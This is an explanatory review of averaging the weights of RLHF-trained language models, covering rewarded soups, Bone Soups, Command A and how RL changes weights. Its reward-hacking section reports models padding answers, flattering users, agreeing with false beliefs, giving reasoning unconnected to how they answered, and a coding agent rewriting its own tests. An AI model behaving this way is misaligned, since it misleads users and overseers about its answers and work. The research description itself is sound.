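# Merging language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback: why it is done, what it costs, and what happens to reward hacking

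## Background: RLHF, reward hacking and averaging weights

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. A developer can run this training several times from the same starting model, then average the weights of the resulting models to make a single model. Weights are the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves, and averaging them is a form of model merging. It requires no further training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the models averaged.

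Researchers have averaged the weights of models trained with RLHF for three main reasons. The first is that people want conflicting things from a model. *Rewarded soups* (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) trained one model per preference so that a user could choose the balance afterwards. The second is that training for reward pulls a model away from its starting point. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) merged repeated runs to get more reward at a given distance from that point. The third is that RLHF erodes a model's earlier abilities. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that averaging the weights from before and after RLHF limited this loss better than nearly every other remedy tested.

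All three aims depend on a reward that only approximates what people want. Models learn to exploit errors in that approximation during training, so anyone who merges them needs to know how averaging their weights affects this behavior.

### How RLHF works

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a three-stage pipeline that begins with a model already trained to predict text from a very large corpus. In supervised fine-tuning, developers produce the starting model by training that model to imitate good answers that people have written.

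Annotators then look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices: a language model whose last layer puts out a single number, a score meant to predict human preference. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Let x be the prompt, y₊ the preferred answer, y₋ the rejected one, r the score, and σ the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training minimises the average, over all the comparisons, of

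−log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the model predicts the human choice with 88% confidence and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions or the loss, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

The last stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The language model now counts as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. An algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model and shifts probability towards those that score well. With π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, the goal is to maximise

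average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy and the starting model behave identically, and grows as the policy more strongly favours answers that the starting model would rarely give.

The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the starting model but limits its reward. The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ). Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. The best policy chooses that answer 73% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.25. These probabilities are the same whether the extra point reflects a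 better answer or a mistake in the reward model.

Drifting far from the starting model does harm even where the reward model is right. When Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, its skill at translation and reading comprehension fell steadily as its reward rose, while its common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. Models' confidence also becomes less reliable. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared seven Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models before and after their developers' full post-training, which covers more than RLHF. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the average gap between a model's stated probability of being right and its actual accuracy rose from between 0.02 and 0.07 to between 0.33 and 0.66, mainly because the models became overconfident, while accuracy barely changed in most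 of them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. It turns the exact solution around, so that the reward of an answer becomes β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Substituting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

−log σ( β log[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)] )

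and a developer can minimise this directly on a fixed set of comparisons, with no sampling from the policy along the way. DPO is simpler and cheaper, and for that reason it turns up often in work on merging; Lin and colleagues, for instance, tried their averaging on DPO as well as PPO. It carries over the assumption that one hidden score explains everybody's choices. Results on DPO-trained models are good evidence about RLHF only to the extent that both methods change the weights in similar ways, which nobody should take for granted.

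### Reward hacking

Training raises the reward model's score, which is called a proxy reward because it stands in for what people wanted. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors, without a matching gain in what it stands for. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly narrower definition, under which the true quality of the answers has to get worse.

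A common form of reward hacking in chatbots is padding. Annotators tend to rate long answers highly, partly because length looks like thoroughness and partly because long answers are hard to check. The reward model picks up this correlation, and the policy learns to pad its answers with repetition, empty phrases and needless explanation. People also like answers that agree with them, so agreement earns reward and the policy learns to go along with users' mistaken beliefs. Bullet points and an authoritative tone can also win approval, whatever the answer contains.

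In *WARM*, a paper on averaging reward models, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trace much of this to the labels. Annotators who are tired or find the task too hard fall back on judging answers by length, bullet points and politeness. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, annotators agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Errors in the labels enter the reward model before policy training starts, so every run that uses that reward model is exposed to them. Other errors arise by chance in a single run, and this difference matters a good deal when the runs' weights are averaged.

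The proxy reward's errors do not show up in its own scores, so researchers need a control reward to detect hacking. This is a separate, more trusted score that is not used in training.

### The overoptimisation curve

Human judgements are the obvious control, but collecting them at every step of many training runs would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the founding quantitative study of the problem, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies while recording the gold model's scores.

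As KL grew, the proxy reward went on rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, reached a peak, and fell. With d for the square root of KL, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. (The paper calls them α and β; its β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient above.) By this formula the peak comes at log d = a/b − 1, and the whole gain has gone by the time d is about 2.7 times larger, or KL about 7.4 times larger. For best-of-n sampling, in which one draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the curve had a different shape, d · (a − b · d). Here the team made a real prediction. They chose the formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

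Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, so in this setting greater capability alone did not make the score collapse earlier.

When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at any given KL, but its gold score at that KL did not measurably improve. The penalty worked like stopping early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. This matters for merging because merging repeated runs is also supposed to deliver more reward at a given KL, and a higher proxy reward may not come with a higher gold score. They also found that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods, since reinforcement learning used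 far more of it than best-of-n did for a comparable gain. A merged model reaches its KL by yet another route, so the curve can't be used directly to predict how much hacking to expect from it.

The gold model was also a reward model, not a person. It shared an architecture with the proxies, and people may object to flaws that neither model would penalise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) nevertheless reports that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, judged by how often GPT-4 preferred their answers, although a plain quadratic in d fits about as well. Correcting the training objective for length did not eliminate the decline. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so the decline seems to come from optimising hard against limited preference data.

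How hard a policy can usefully be optimized against a proxy reward model depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of whichever was smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the KL budget a policy can usefully use therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. They tested best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the starting model's answers, so the law for full reinforcement learning may differ in its details.

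Wang and colleagues conclude that the pattern persists in current models, across RLHF, DPO and best-of-n sampling. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline but helps less each time. The habits have also grown more elaborate. Besides padding and flattery, the survey describes models that write plausible reasoning unconnected to how they reached the answer, and models that stretch out their reasoning with useless rounds of self-correction. Developers now also train on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as an answer key or a test suite, but models can exploit these too. For example, a coding agent can rewrite the tests it is supposed to pass. In one benchmark of twelve models, the larger ones flattered more, apparently because they were better at inferring what the user believed.

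### Task vectors and linear averaging

Merging means combining models of the same architecture into one by arithmetic on their weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) contrasts it with an ensemble, which keeps all the models, runs each on every prompt and averages their predictions.

The basic unit is the task vector: a trained model's weights minus the weights of the model it started from. If θ₀ is the starting model and θ₁ is a source model, one of the separately trained models that go into the merge, then the task vector is τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀. Linear averaging takes a weighted mean of the source models, with shares λ₁, λ₂ and so on that add up to one. This comes to the same thing as adding the weighted mean of the task vectors to the starting model:

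θ_merged = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

Take an imaginary model with three weights, two training runs, A and B, and equal shares.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Task vector of run A | +0.6 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Task vector of run B | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Mean of the task vectors | +0.6 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Merged model | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.9 |

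Both runs raised weight 1 by the same amount, so averaging keeps the whole change. They moved weight 2 in opposite directions, and the changes cancel. Only run B changed weight 3, and half of its change remains. Averaging may also roughly preserve the habits the runs share and dilute those they don't, but the table can't establish this because a habit such as flattery isn't stored in a single weight.

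The mean task vector is also shorter than either original (0.61 against 0.72 and 0.75), so the merged model is closer to the starting model than either trained model is. Spherical interpolation is a variant that keeps the length. Adding the task vectors without halving them gives a longer vector than either original and would raise weight 1 by 1.2, more than either run did.

### Why averaging weights can work at all

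A neural network is not linear in its weights, and there is no obvious reason why a point halfway between two good models should be a good model. Often it is, and the name for this finding is linear mode connectivity. Rame and colleagues state it for rewards. For any λ between 0 and 1,

R( (1−λ)θ₁ + λθ₂ ) ≥ (1−λ)·R(θ₁) + λ·R(θ₂)

If one source model scores 6 and the other 8, the midpoint must score at least 7. Song and Zheng's looser version requires only that the midpoint be about as good as the worse model, so a score of 6 would be enough. Rame and colleagues call their version a working hypothesis. They prove that it holds approximately in a simplified setting and otherwise rely on experiments.

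The R in that inequality is the proxy reward. A merged model can satisfy the inequality and still hack the reward as badly as its source models do, because the hacking may be what produced the high proxy score. Connectivity on the control reward requires a separate measurement.

The source models need a common origin because the units inside a network have no natural order. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies the two results by output weights and adds them. With input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), the network returns its input. Swapping the two units changes both pairs to (−1, 1), but the network still returns its input. Averaging the original and swapped networks makes every weight zero, so the merged network returns zero for every input.

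Networks trained from scratch end up with their units in unrelated orders, so averaging their weights scrambles their features. Fine-tuning from a common model largely avoids this, since each unit keeps the role that pre-training gave it. Ramé and colleagues note in *WARM* that connectivity fails when models share only a random initialisation and then do all their learning separately. Long shared pre-training helps because it keeps later changes small. Song and Zheng show that the loss at the midpoint between two models can exceed their average loss by at most (L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the loss surface curves. Small changes matter because doubling the distance between the models quadruples this bound.

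The same reasoning explains how averaging weights relates to averaging outputs. Small changes to a network's weights have nearly proportional effects on its output, so when the source models lie close together, the merged model's output is close to the mean of theirs, as Rame and colleagues show. The approximation gets worse as the models move further apart. For example, a model might multiply its input by the product of two weights that both start at 1. If one run raises the first weight by 0.2 and another raises the second by 0.2, each trained model multiplies by 1.2 and the merged one by 1.21. If the runs raise their weights by 2 instead, each trained model multiplies by 3 and the merged one by 4.

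Sending each prompt at random to one of two models, only one of which pads its answers, would produce padding about half as often as using the padding model alone. Averaging the two models' weights is less predictable, since the padding might disappear or might persist in every answer at a reduced length. Ramé and colleagues found a similar difference in reward models, where averaging the weights of several models reduced memorization of wrong labels, while averaging their scores preserved it.

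## Merging models trained on different rewards

An RLHF run maximises a single number, so developers have to settle people's disagreements before it starts. They can do this without noticing, by fitting one reward model to everyone's choices. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a long answer and the rest prefer a short one. The Bradley–Terry model then scores the long answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. If the starting model is equally likely to write either, the best policy at β = 0.1 writes the long one 98% of the time.

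Fitting a separate reward model to each preference shows where the preferences disagree, but training a policy on the scores brings the conflict back. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on a dataset that rates helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
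| PPO on helpfulness alone | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| PPO on harmlessness alone | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| GAPO, on both at once | 7.48 | 7.92 |

Training on helpfulness alone cut the share of harmless answers from 69% to 39%. Training on harmlessness alone raised it to 99%, but made the model much less helpful than it was at the start. GAPO, the team's own method, computes a separate gradient for each goal at each training step, rescales the gradients, and looks for a direction that improves both goals. One run produced one good compromise, but a single fixed policy can't provide the different compromises needed for a children's homework helper and a tool for security researchers.

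The older approach, multi-objective reinforcement learning, trains a separate model for each of a set of reward weightings. With two rewards, each run uses the reward (1 − μ)·R₁ + μ·R₂ with a different value of μ. Users then choose the model they judge best. Small changes in preference can change the best policy considerably, so the weightings have to be close together. For four rewards weighted in steps of 0.1, this would take 286 training runs, whereas merging takes four.

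### The rewarded soups recipe

Rame and colleagues average the weights of the models, whereas the older method averages the rewards. They first fine-tune a separate copy of the same starting model on each reward, keeping the architecture, settings and algorithm the same. The runs are independent, so they can take place at the same time or in different organisations.

The second step is to average the source models linearly, giving each a nonnegative coefficient λ. With two rewards, raising λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 produces eleven models, nine of them new, without further training.

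The last step, choosing λ, can wait until the user's preferences are known. The developer runs each candidate on validation prompts, scores the answers by the user's criterion and keeps the best candidate. A user who can already assign numerical weights to their priorities may skip the search and use those weights as λ. Rame and colleagues tried both methods on image captioning, and both came close to the best available result.

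### Two hypotheses and a lemma

The recipe depends on two claims that Rame and colleagues call working hypotheses. The first is that linear mode connectivity holds for all the rewards at once, even though each source model was trained on only one. That is, a merged model should score at least the weighted mean of the source models' scores on each reward.

Connectivity alone doesn't make a merge useful, because it only guarantees that mean as a minimum, which can be very low. An equal merge of the two single-goal Mistral models in the table above would satisfy the hypothesis even if it scored only 1.16 for helpfulness and 0.64 for harmlessness, both worse than the starting model.

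The second hypothesis is much stronger. It says that the merged models cover the Pareto front, which is the set of models that no other model can improve on by one reward without losing on another. For every combination of rewards on the front, some λ would give a merged model that achieves it. The front depends on what the training procedure can reach, and the true front is unknown. Rame and colleagues therefore test the hypothesis by comparing merged models with models trained directly on weighted rewards, keeping everything else the same.

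Lemma 1 draws out what the second hypothesis would mean for users. Suppose that a user's true reward is a weighted sum of the proxy rewards,

R̂ = μ₁R₁ + … + μ_NR_N

with no negative weights and a total of one. If the merged models cover the Pareto front, then some λ gives a model that is optimal for R̂. The proof is short. Take the best model for R̂, and suppose every weight is above zero. No other model can match it on all the rewards and beat it on one, because that model would have a higher sum. So it lies on the Pareto front, and by the hypothesis a merged model earns the same rewards and the same sum. The lemma promises only that a suitable λ exists, and this λ need not equal μ.

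The restriction to weighted sums is serious. A weighted sum lets many very helpful answers make up for an occasional dangerous one, so it cannot represent the preference of a user who needs every answer to clear a safety threshold. No weighting of the proxies can express something that none of them measures, or remove an error that they all share. Rame and colleagues found, encouragingly, that merging helped on some captioning metrics that are not weighted sums of the two they had trained on, but the lemma does not cover those metrics.

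Their proof that the hypotheses approximately hold assumes that each reward falls away from its peak as a quadratic function of the weights. It also assumes that the rewards' Hessians, the matrices that describe how sharply each reward curves in each direction, are co-diagonalisable. This means the Hessians share one set of axes, though the curvature along each axis may differ between rewards. The quadratic assumption is reasonable while the models stay close together, since a smooth function looks roughly quadratic over a short distance. There is no comparable reason to expect two real reward models to share their axes. Even under both assumptions, the theory only bounds how far a merged model can fall short of the best one.

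### The experiments on LLaMA-7B

For the language experiments, Rame and colleagues started with an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. They trained it with PPO and low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights frozen and learn small additions to them. The tasks were summarising Reuters news and Reddit posts, answering Stack Exchange questions, writing film reviews and acting as a general assistant. Each task used two openly available reward models. For news summaries, one mainly rewarded completeness and the other rewarded factual accuracy.

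On each task, the merged models scored above the straight line between the two source models, as the first hypothesis requires. Their curve also passed through or near the score of a model trained on the average of the two rewards. For the two summarising tasks, the researchers trained models on a range of weightings of the two rewards and compared the fronts by hypervolume. Hypervolume here is the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

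| Task | Rewarded soups, 2 runs | One run per weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Merging did about 8% worse on the news and about 1% better on Reddit. The Reddit result is best read as a tie, because there is only one figure per front and no measure of how much it would vary between repeated runs. Two runs came close to matching a whole series, which supports the second hypothesis well as a rule of thumb. This can't establish that the merged models are optimal, because they were compared with another imperfect training method.

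The scores also came from the reward models used to train the policies, applied to new prompts. If both methods had learned to exploit the same weakness in those models, the two fronts would still have matched. The comparison included no control reward or human judges, so it provides little evidence for or against reward hacking.

In another test, Rame and colleagues averaged four assistant models in equal shares, each trained on a different reward model, and again found a reasonable balance. But all four reward models were meant to judge whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training, so their disagreement was much milder than the one between helpfulness and harmlessness in the Mistral experiment.

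Their image work revealed a harder conflict. They trained three models to draw a box around an object described in words, with separate rewards for small, medium and large objects. Training for small objects made the model worse at large ones. An equal average of the three models performed about as well as the model had before reinforcement learning, so the gains had largely cancelled out. A single model trained on the combined reward did no better, which suggests that the goals were hard to reconcile.

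### Personalized Soups and human judges

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied the same basic recipe to three pairs of deliberately conflicting preferences. An answer could be suited to a schoolchild or a doctoral student, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. A simulated user picked one preference from each pair, which gives eight possible users. Starting from Tulu-7B, the team trained six policies with PPO, one per preference, and merged the three that each user had chosen.

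GPT-4 supplied the preference labels for training. The main alternative to merging, prompted multi-objective RL, was a single policy trained on all eight combinations of preferences, with the user's three preferences included in its prompt. The researchers compared merging, this policy and four simpler methods in pairs, on 50 prompts for each of the eight users. GPT-4 and 24 hired crowdworkers judged the answers.

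| Average win rate against the other methods | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| Prompted multi-objective RL | 52.5% | 58.7% |

In direct comparison, GPT-4 favoured the merged models in 53% of the decided cases, while people favoured the prompted policy in 56%. GPT-4 had also written the training labels, so its judgments are closer to a proxy reward, and the human judgments are closer to a control reward. This doesn't show that merging encourages reward hacking, because both methods learned from GPT-4's labels and the human differences come from only 50 prompts, which Jang and colleagues had also used to choose which training checkpoints to keep.

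Merging was much easier to extend. When the team added sassy and sarcastic styles, they had to retrain the prompted policy on sixteen combinations, but merging required training only two new policies. GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 59% of decided cases on this larger set, for which the team reported no human evaluation.

The experiment never merged two policies from the same pair of opposites. A user could ask for an answer that was simple and thorough, which is awkward but possible, but nobody asked for one halfway between concise and thorough. The experiment therefore tested whether merging can combine different qualities. It did not test whether merging can find good compromises between direct opposites, which users may also want.

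Rame and colleagues warn that letting each person choose a mixture could also reinforce users' biases and narrow what they read. They suggest limiting the choice, and say that models trained on diverse and carefully inspected rewards could set the limits.

### The fault that Bone Soups finds

In rewarded soups each source model trains on one reward and ignores the rest. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, argue that this puts the source models in the wrong places, so that the line between them can miss the best compromise. They give an example with two weights, x and y, and two rewards:

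r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

Training on r₁ alone leads to the point (1, 1), and training on r₂ alone leads to (3, −1). Merging the two models in equal shares gives the midpoint, (2, 0). For a user who values both rewards equally, the best point is (2, −0.6). This point is off the line between the two models because r₂ falls four times as steeply as r₁ in the y direction, so the best y value is closer to r₂'s peak.

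Both rewards are quadratic and share their axes, so the example meets the assumptions of Rame and colleagues' theory. The first hypothesis holds in it, but the second holds only approximately, and the size of the error depends on how λ is chosen. The shortcut of using the user's priorities as λ gives the midpoint, where the user's average reward is −3.5, compared with −2.6 at the best possible point. Searching along the line for a better λ, as the original recipe allows, raises the reward to −2.86, which closes about 70% of the gap.

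The remedy is to train every source model on a mixture in which one reward dominates. Suppose the first model trains on 0.6·r₁ + 0.4·r₂ and the second on 0.4·r₁ + 0.6·r₂. Their best points are (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71), and the midpoint is (2, −0.58), worth about −2.60. Xie and colleagues choose the dominant reward's weight from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by training briefly with each and comparing the resulting fronts.

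The method also has to convert a user's priorities into merging coefficients, because each source model is now trained on a mixture of rewards. If B is the matrix of training mixtures and μ the user's priorities, the coefficients λ solve Bλ = μ. With two rewards and a dominant share of 0.7 in each mixture, a user who cares only about the first reward gets coefficients of 1.75 and −0.75. These put the merged model well outside the segment between the two source models, where linear mode connectivity does not guarantee good performance. The method may also move the merged model further from the starting model, by a factor tuned on validation data.

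In the tests, hypervolume has its more usual meaning, the area that a front covers, so here higher is better.

| Trade-off | Rewarded soups | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful against harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpful against humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Faithful summary against general preference | 0.61 | 1.12 |

These results are for LLaMA-2 7B. With the smaller model T5-large, on long answers to factual questions, Bone Soups also beat rewarded soups on all three pairs of goals, though usually by a smaller margin. Some of the lead may come from the extra push away from the starting model, and nearly all the scores come from the reward models used in training. Bone Soups also did better in a GPT-4 evaluation on one pair of goals, factuality and relevance, but the team ran no human evaluation. The geometric objection to rewarded soups is sound, but it is less clear how much it matters to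 people using the models.

### Merging against training on everything at once

Developers who want a balanced model and don't need to adjust it later can mix the preference data and train once. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared this approach with merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They trained with DPO, so their results are only indirect evidence about RLHF. For merging, they trained five source models: one for each goal, one for helpfulness with honesty, and one for helpfulness with harmlessness. They tested the models on separate benchmarks, including mathematics, coding, hallucination and safety, which are a better check on real quality than a training reward.

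The figures below are gains over the starting model, averaged across the three goals.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best single source model | +9.68% | +0.39% |
| Rewarded soup | +9.60% | −0.16% |
| Best data mixture | +10.16% | +1.53% |
| RESM, the team's own merge | +14.97% | +3.36% |

The rewarded soup beat the average of its five source models on both Llama and Mistral, but it didn't beat the best of them or the best data mixture. It improved Llama by 4.18% but left Mistral 0.84% worse than before. The goals also conflicted more on Mistral. Training it for honesty lowered its harmlessness score by 5.2%, and training it for harmlessness lowered its honesty score by 5.1%. On Llama, the drops were 3.4% and 0.3%. Two models are too few to prove a connection between stronger conflict and smaller gains, but the pattern fits the object-detection result, where strong conflict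 cancelled the gains.

Nearly two thirds of the Llama soup's average gain came from harmlessness, which rose by 19%. Yang and colleagues measured harmlessness with two tests, OR-Bench and SaladBench. All of the improvement came from a useful drop in needless refusals, which raised the OR-Bench score from 27 to 50. On SaladBench, which covers safety, the merged model slipped from 91.2 to 90.9.

RESM did better by splitting each layer of the task vectors into separate components, reducing the overlap between components from different models, and giving less influence to changes that look like noise. This suggests that much of what plain averaging loses comes from interference between the source models, and that some of that loss can be avoided without new training. Four other elaborate merges also beat the rewarded soup on both models, but others fell well short of it on Llama, where TIES gained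 only 0.49%.

Another alternative keeps the trade-off adjustable by putting the user's priorities in the prompt as numbers. A single policy is given these numbers alongside the question and is trained on many different sets of them. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, favour this approach partly because it avoids training and storing several models. But they found that with MO-ODPO, which they consider the strongest earlier method of this kind, the policy's answers didn't vary enough with the numbers, and answers written for different priorities earned heavily overlapping rewards.

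Their method, MI-EPO, adds a second term to the DPO loss. After the policy writes an answer for one set of priorities, training makes that answer less likely under another set drawn at random. Different priorities should then lead to recognisably different answers. Merging has an advantage here because λ changes the weights directly, so the user does not depend on the policy responding to a few numbers in a prompt. The earlier comparison in *Bone Soups* is consistent with this. Rewards-in-Context, a prompt-based method, produced only six to eight distinct points on its fronts, while the merging methods produced eleven. On the summarising task, however, Rewards-in-Context covered the largest area of any method tested.

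### Expert merging in production: Command A

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes merging at a much larger scale, in a commercial model with 111 billion parameters. Cohere divided the work after pre-training among teams, each building an expert model in one area: code, mathematics, safety, multilingual use, long documents, or retrieval with tool use. The teams first trained six experts by supervised fine-tuning and averaged them into one model. From that model they trained six more, which the report calls "RL experts", and averaged those too.

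The name is broader than the training that Cohere goes on to describe.

| Expert | Training before the second merge |
|---|---|
| Code | CoPG on unit-test results and preference pairs |
| Mathematics | CoPG on human-rated or correct-and-incorrect pairs |
| Retrieval and tool use | CoPG on preference judgements |
| Multilingual | DPO on preference pairs |
| Safety | IPO, a relative of DPO, mixed with supervised training |
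| Long documents | Supervised fine-tuning is the only training described |

Contrastive policy gradient (CoPG) is a reinforcement learning method that can learn from a fixed set of scored answers. For each answer it takes the reward minus β · log(π/π₀), and it penalises any difference in this quantity between two answers to the same prompt. The penalty is zero when the policy exactly solves the RLHF objective. The code expert is the clearest case of reinforcement learning, because its reward was verifiable. An answer scored the share of unit tests it passed, or −1 if it contained no valid code. The mathematics and retrieval experts were trained with the same algorithm on preference data. All of this training was offline, on stored answers. The usual form of RLHF, in which the policy generates new answers and a reward model scores them, came only after the merging.

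Cohere chose the averaging coefficients by hand, raising an expert's weight where a merged candidate was weak and then trying small variations. It also tried spherical interpolation and task-vector methods but found no significant improvement over linear averaging. The merged model's scores averaged 1.8% below the experts' own, with the largest drop in code, and most were within 2.5% of the best expert's.

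These results depended on preparing the experts for merging. Small differences in style or formatting between experts could damage the merge, so each team included some data from the other areas. The strongest mathematics model was sometimes a poor choice because it merged badly with the rest. Cohere concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than the best performance from each. Merging took little compute, but the company tracked about 500 measures, and testing every candidate on them became the bottleneck.

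Cohere trained the merged model further, first with supervised training on highly rated answers and then by alternating between offline preference training and online RLHF. Human judges comparing the models with GPT-4o gave an earlier merged version a win rate of 43% on general prompts and 30% on code, and gave the final model 50% and 47%. Cohere says the alternation helped limit reward model hacking, but reports no measurement of hacking before or after the merge.

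Command A is good evidence that averaging can combine specialised skills in a very large model. It is weaker evidence that rewarded soups can serve conflicting preferences, because Cohere's experts mostly covered different subjects. Cohere also fixed one set of coefficients before release, so users could not choose λ.

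## When merging models trained with reinforcement learning works and when it fails

Cohere's merged model scored only 1.8% below its experts on average, but the teams had prepared those experts for merging. When other researchers merged models trained with reinforcement learning (RL), the results ranged from a small gain to a score below the starting model's. The way RL changes the weights partly explains this range.

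### What reinforcement learning does to the weights

For *WARP*, Ramé and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 7B with the same reward model, changing only the order of the prompts. The task vectors from separate runs were about 90° apart, whereas earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had reported angles of 40° to 80°. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the angles differ because each RL policy learns from its own answers, while supervised models all imitate the same reference answers.

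Linear averaging shortens the changes more when the angle between them is larger. If two task vectors have equal length and the angle between them is Ω, their mean has √((1 + cos Ω)/2) times that length. The mean keeps 87% of the length at 60° and 71% at 90°, so averaging weakens the changes from RL more.

Random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so the runs might have had nothing in common. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, checked this with two copies of Qwen3-8B, one trained on easy tasks and the other on harder ones from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps. The cosine of the angle between their task vectors rose from 0.002 after one round of training to 0.10 after nine, an angle of about 84°. It stayed below 0.0001 for random changes of the same shape and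 was about 0.8 for two checkpoints of a single run. The two models had learned a little in common. Where both had changed the same weight, they moved it in the same direction 51.9% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

RL also tends to leave many weights unchanged. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by less than 0.00001. In three RL-trained 7B maths models, 86%, 77% and 47% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 2%, 3% and 22% in three supervised models. There are many exceptions. In one supervised 1.5B model, 60% of the weights were unchanged, and RL changes more weights the longer it runs. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, found that RL had changed 3.2% of the weights in a coding agent, 46.2% in a tool-use agent and 54.3% in a long-context memory agent.

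The changes are also small. *Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of Llama-3.1-8B's task vectors after three kinds of training.

| Training | Maths | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on a fixed dataset | 6.50 | 7.75 | 4.83 |
| Supervised, on the model's own best answers | 2.36 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
| RL | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

### Evidence that RL-trained models merge well

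Small changes to a few weights should be easy to combine, and Ren and colleagues found that they were. They trained models on five tasks that a program can grade: mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking search results. For each task, they trained one model with supervised learning and another with GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. They then merged the models in pairs and averaged each task's score across the pairs that included it.

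Besides linear averaging, they tried three methods that work on task vectors. One of these, task arithmetic, adds the task vectors and multiplies the sum by a chosen factor.

TIES first discards the smallest changes in each task vector. For each weight, it then totals the remaining positive and negative changes separately and averages only the changes in the direction with the larger total. If three models change a weight by +0.6, +0.2 and −0.4, the positive total is larger, so TIES averages the two positive changes and applies +0.4. A plain mean of all three would give +0.13.

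DARE removes weight changes at random and scales up the rest. For example, if it drops 90% of the changes, it multiplies the others by ten. This keeps the expected change to each weight the same, while fewer changes from different models affect the same weight. Ren and colleagues used DARE with TIES.

| Merging method | Mean loss, supervised | Mean loss, RL | RL loss on logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
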